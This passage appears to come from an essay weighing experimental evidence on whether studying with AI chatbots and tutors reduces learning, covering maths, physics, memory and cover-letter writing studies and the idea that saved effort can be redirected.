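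Many students had just asked the plain chatbot for the answer. This fits the inference from Thompson's account, if working out a solution plays the same part in mathematics that composing plays in writing. But the trial can't separate the effect of copying from the effect of wrong answers. GPT-4 solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, so students sometimes got a wrong method from the plain chatbot. The tutor withheld answers and also had the correct ones to work from, and either change might explain why its users avoided the loss. Current models would make few mistakes on school mathematics, which should remove the harm from bad answers but would also make copying more rewarding.

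Students who used the tutor more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than the students with books. A school that judged the tutor by those practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much students learned from it. The trial covered only one school and four sessions, and it tested students immediately after practice. It doesn't show whether students would learn to use either chatbot better over a year.

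Other AI tutors have had better results. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard gave 194 physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class built around discussion and group problems. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor took them through the material one step at a time and, like Bastani's, was given worked solutions. The students were motivated and attended a very selective university, and they were tested soon after the lesson. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that studying with a chatbot is generally bad for learning. The effect depends largely on whether students still have to work out the next step themselves.

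### Effort freed for something else

A defender of chatbots can concede that people learn less about whatever they hand over, but argue that the saved effort can go to something better. A student who doesn't struggle with the wording of an essay might have more attention for its argument. Thompson made a similar argument about memory in 2013.

Good experimental evidence supports one version of this reply, that relying on a machine to store one thing can help a person learn the next. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had people study a list of words in one computer file and then a list in another. People remembered more of the second list when they could save the first file before opening the second. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or when the first file held too little to interfere with learning the second.

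But the experiment gave people a second list to learn, and saved effort helps learning only if the person, or a teacher, has another use for it. A student who finishes an essay in five minutes has no second list and may watch television. In the Turkish trial, the plain chatbot saved students a lot of work during practice, but the exam results suggest that they did not use the saved effort to understand the method. Two of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did, by questioning the AI about the code it had written, though nobody had told them to.

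In *Learning not cheating* (2025), Benjamin Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters, some with an AI writing tool and some without, and then write one with no help. Surprisingly, those who had practised with AI improved more, although they had spent less time and typed less. The advantage was still there a day later. People who only saw an AI-written letter and could not edit it improved about as much as those who had used the tool.

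This counts against a strong version of the inference from Thompson's account, that people learn to write only by composing. These participants seem to have learned from a good example, as writers have long done. But cover letters are highly conventional, and a reader can pick up most of the conventions from one good letter. The experiment measured how good the letters were. An example can teach someone how to put together a persuasive letter, but it doesn't make them defend an opinion of their own, which Weinberg said blogging does.
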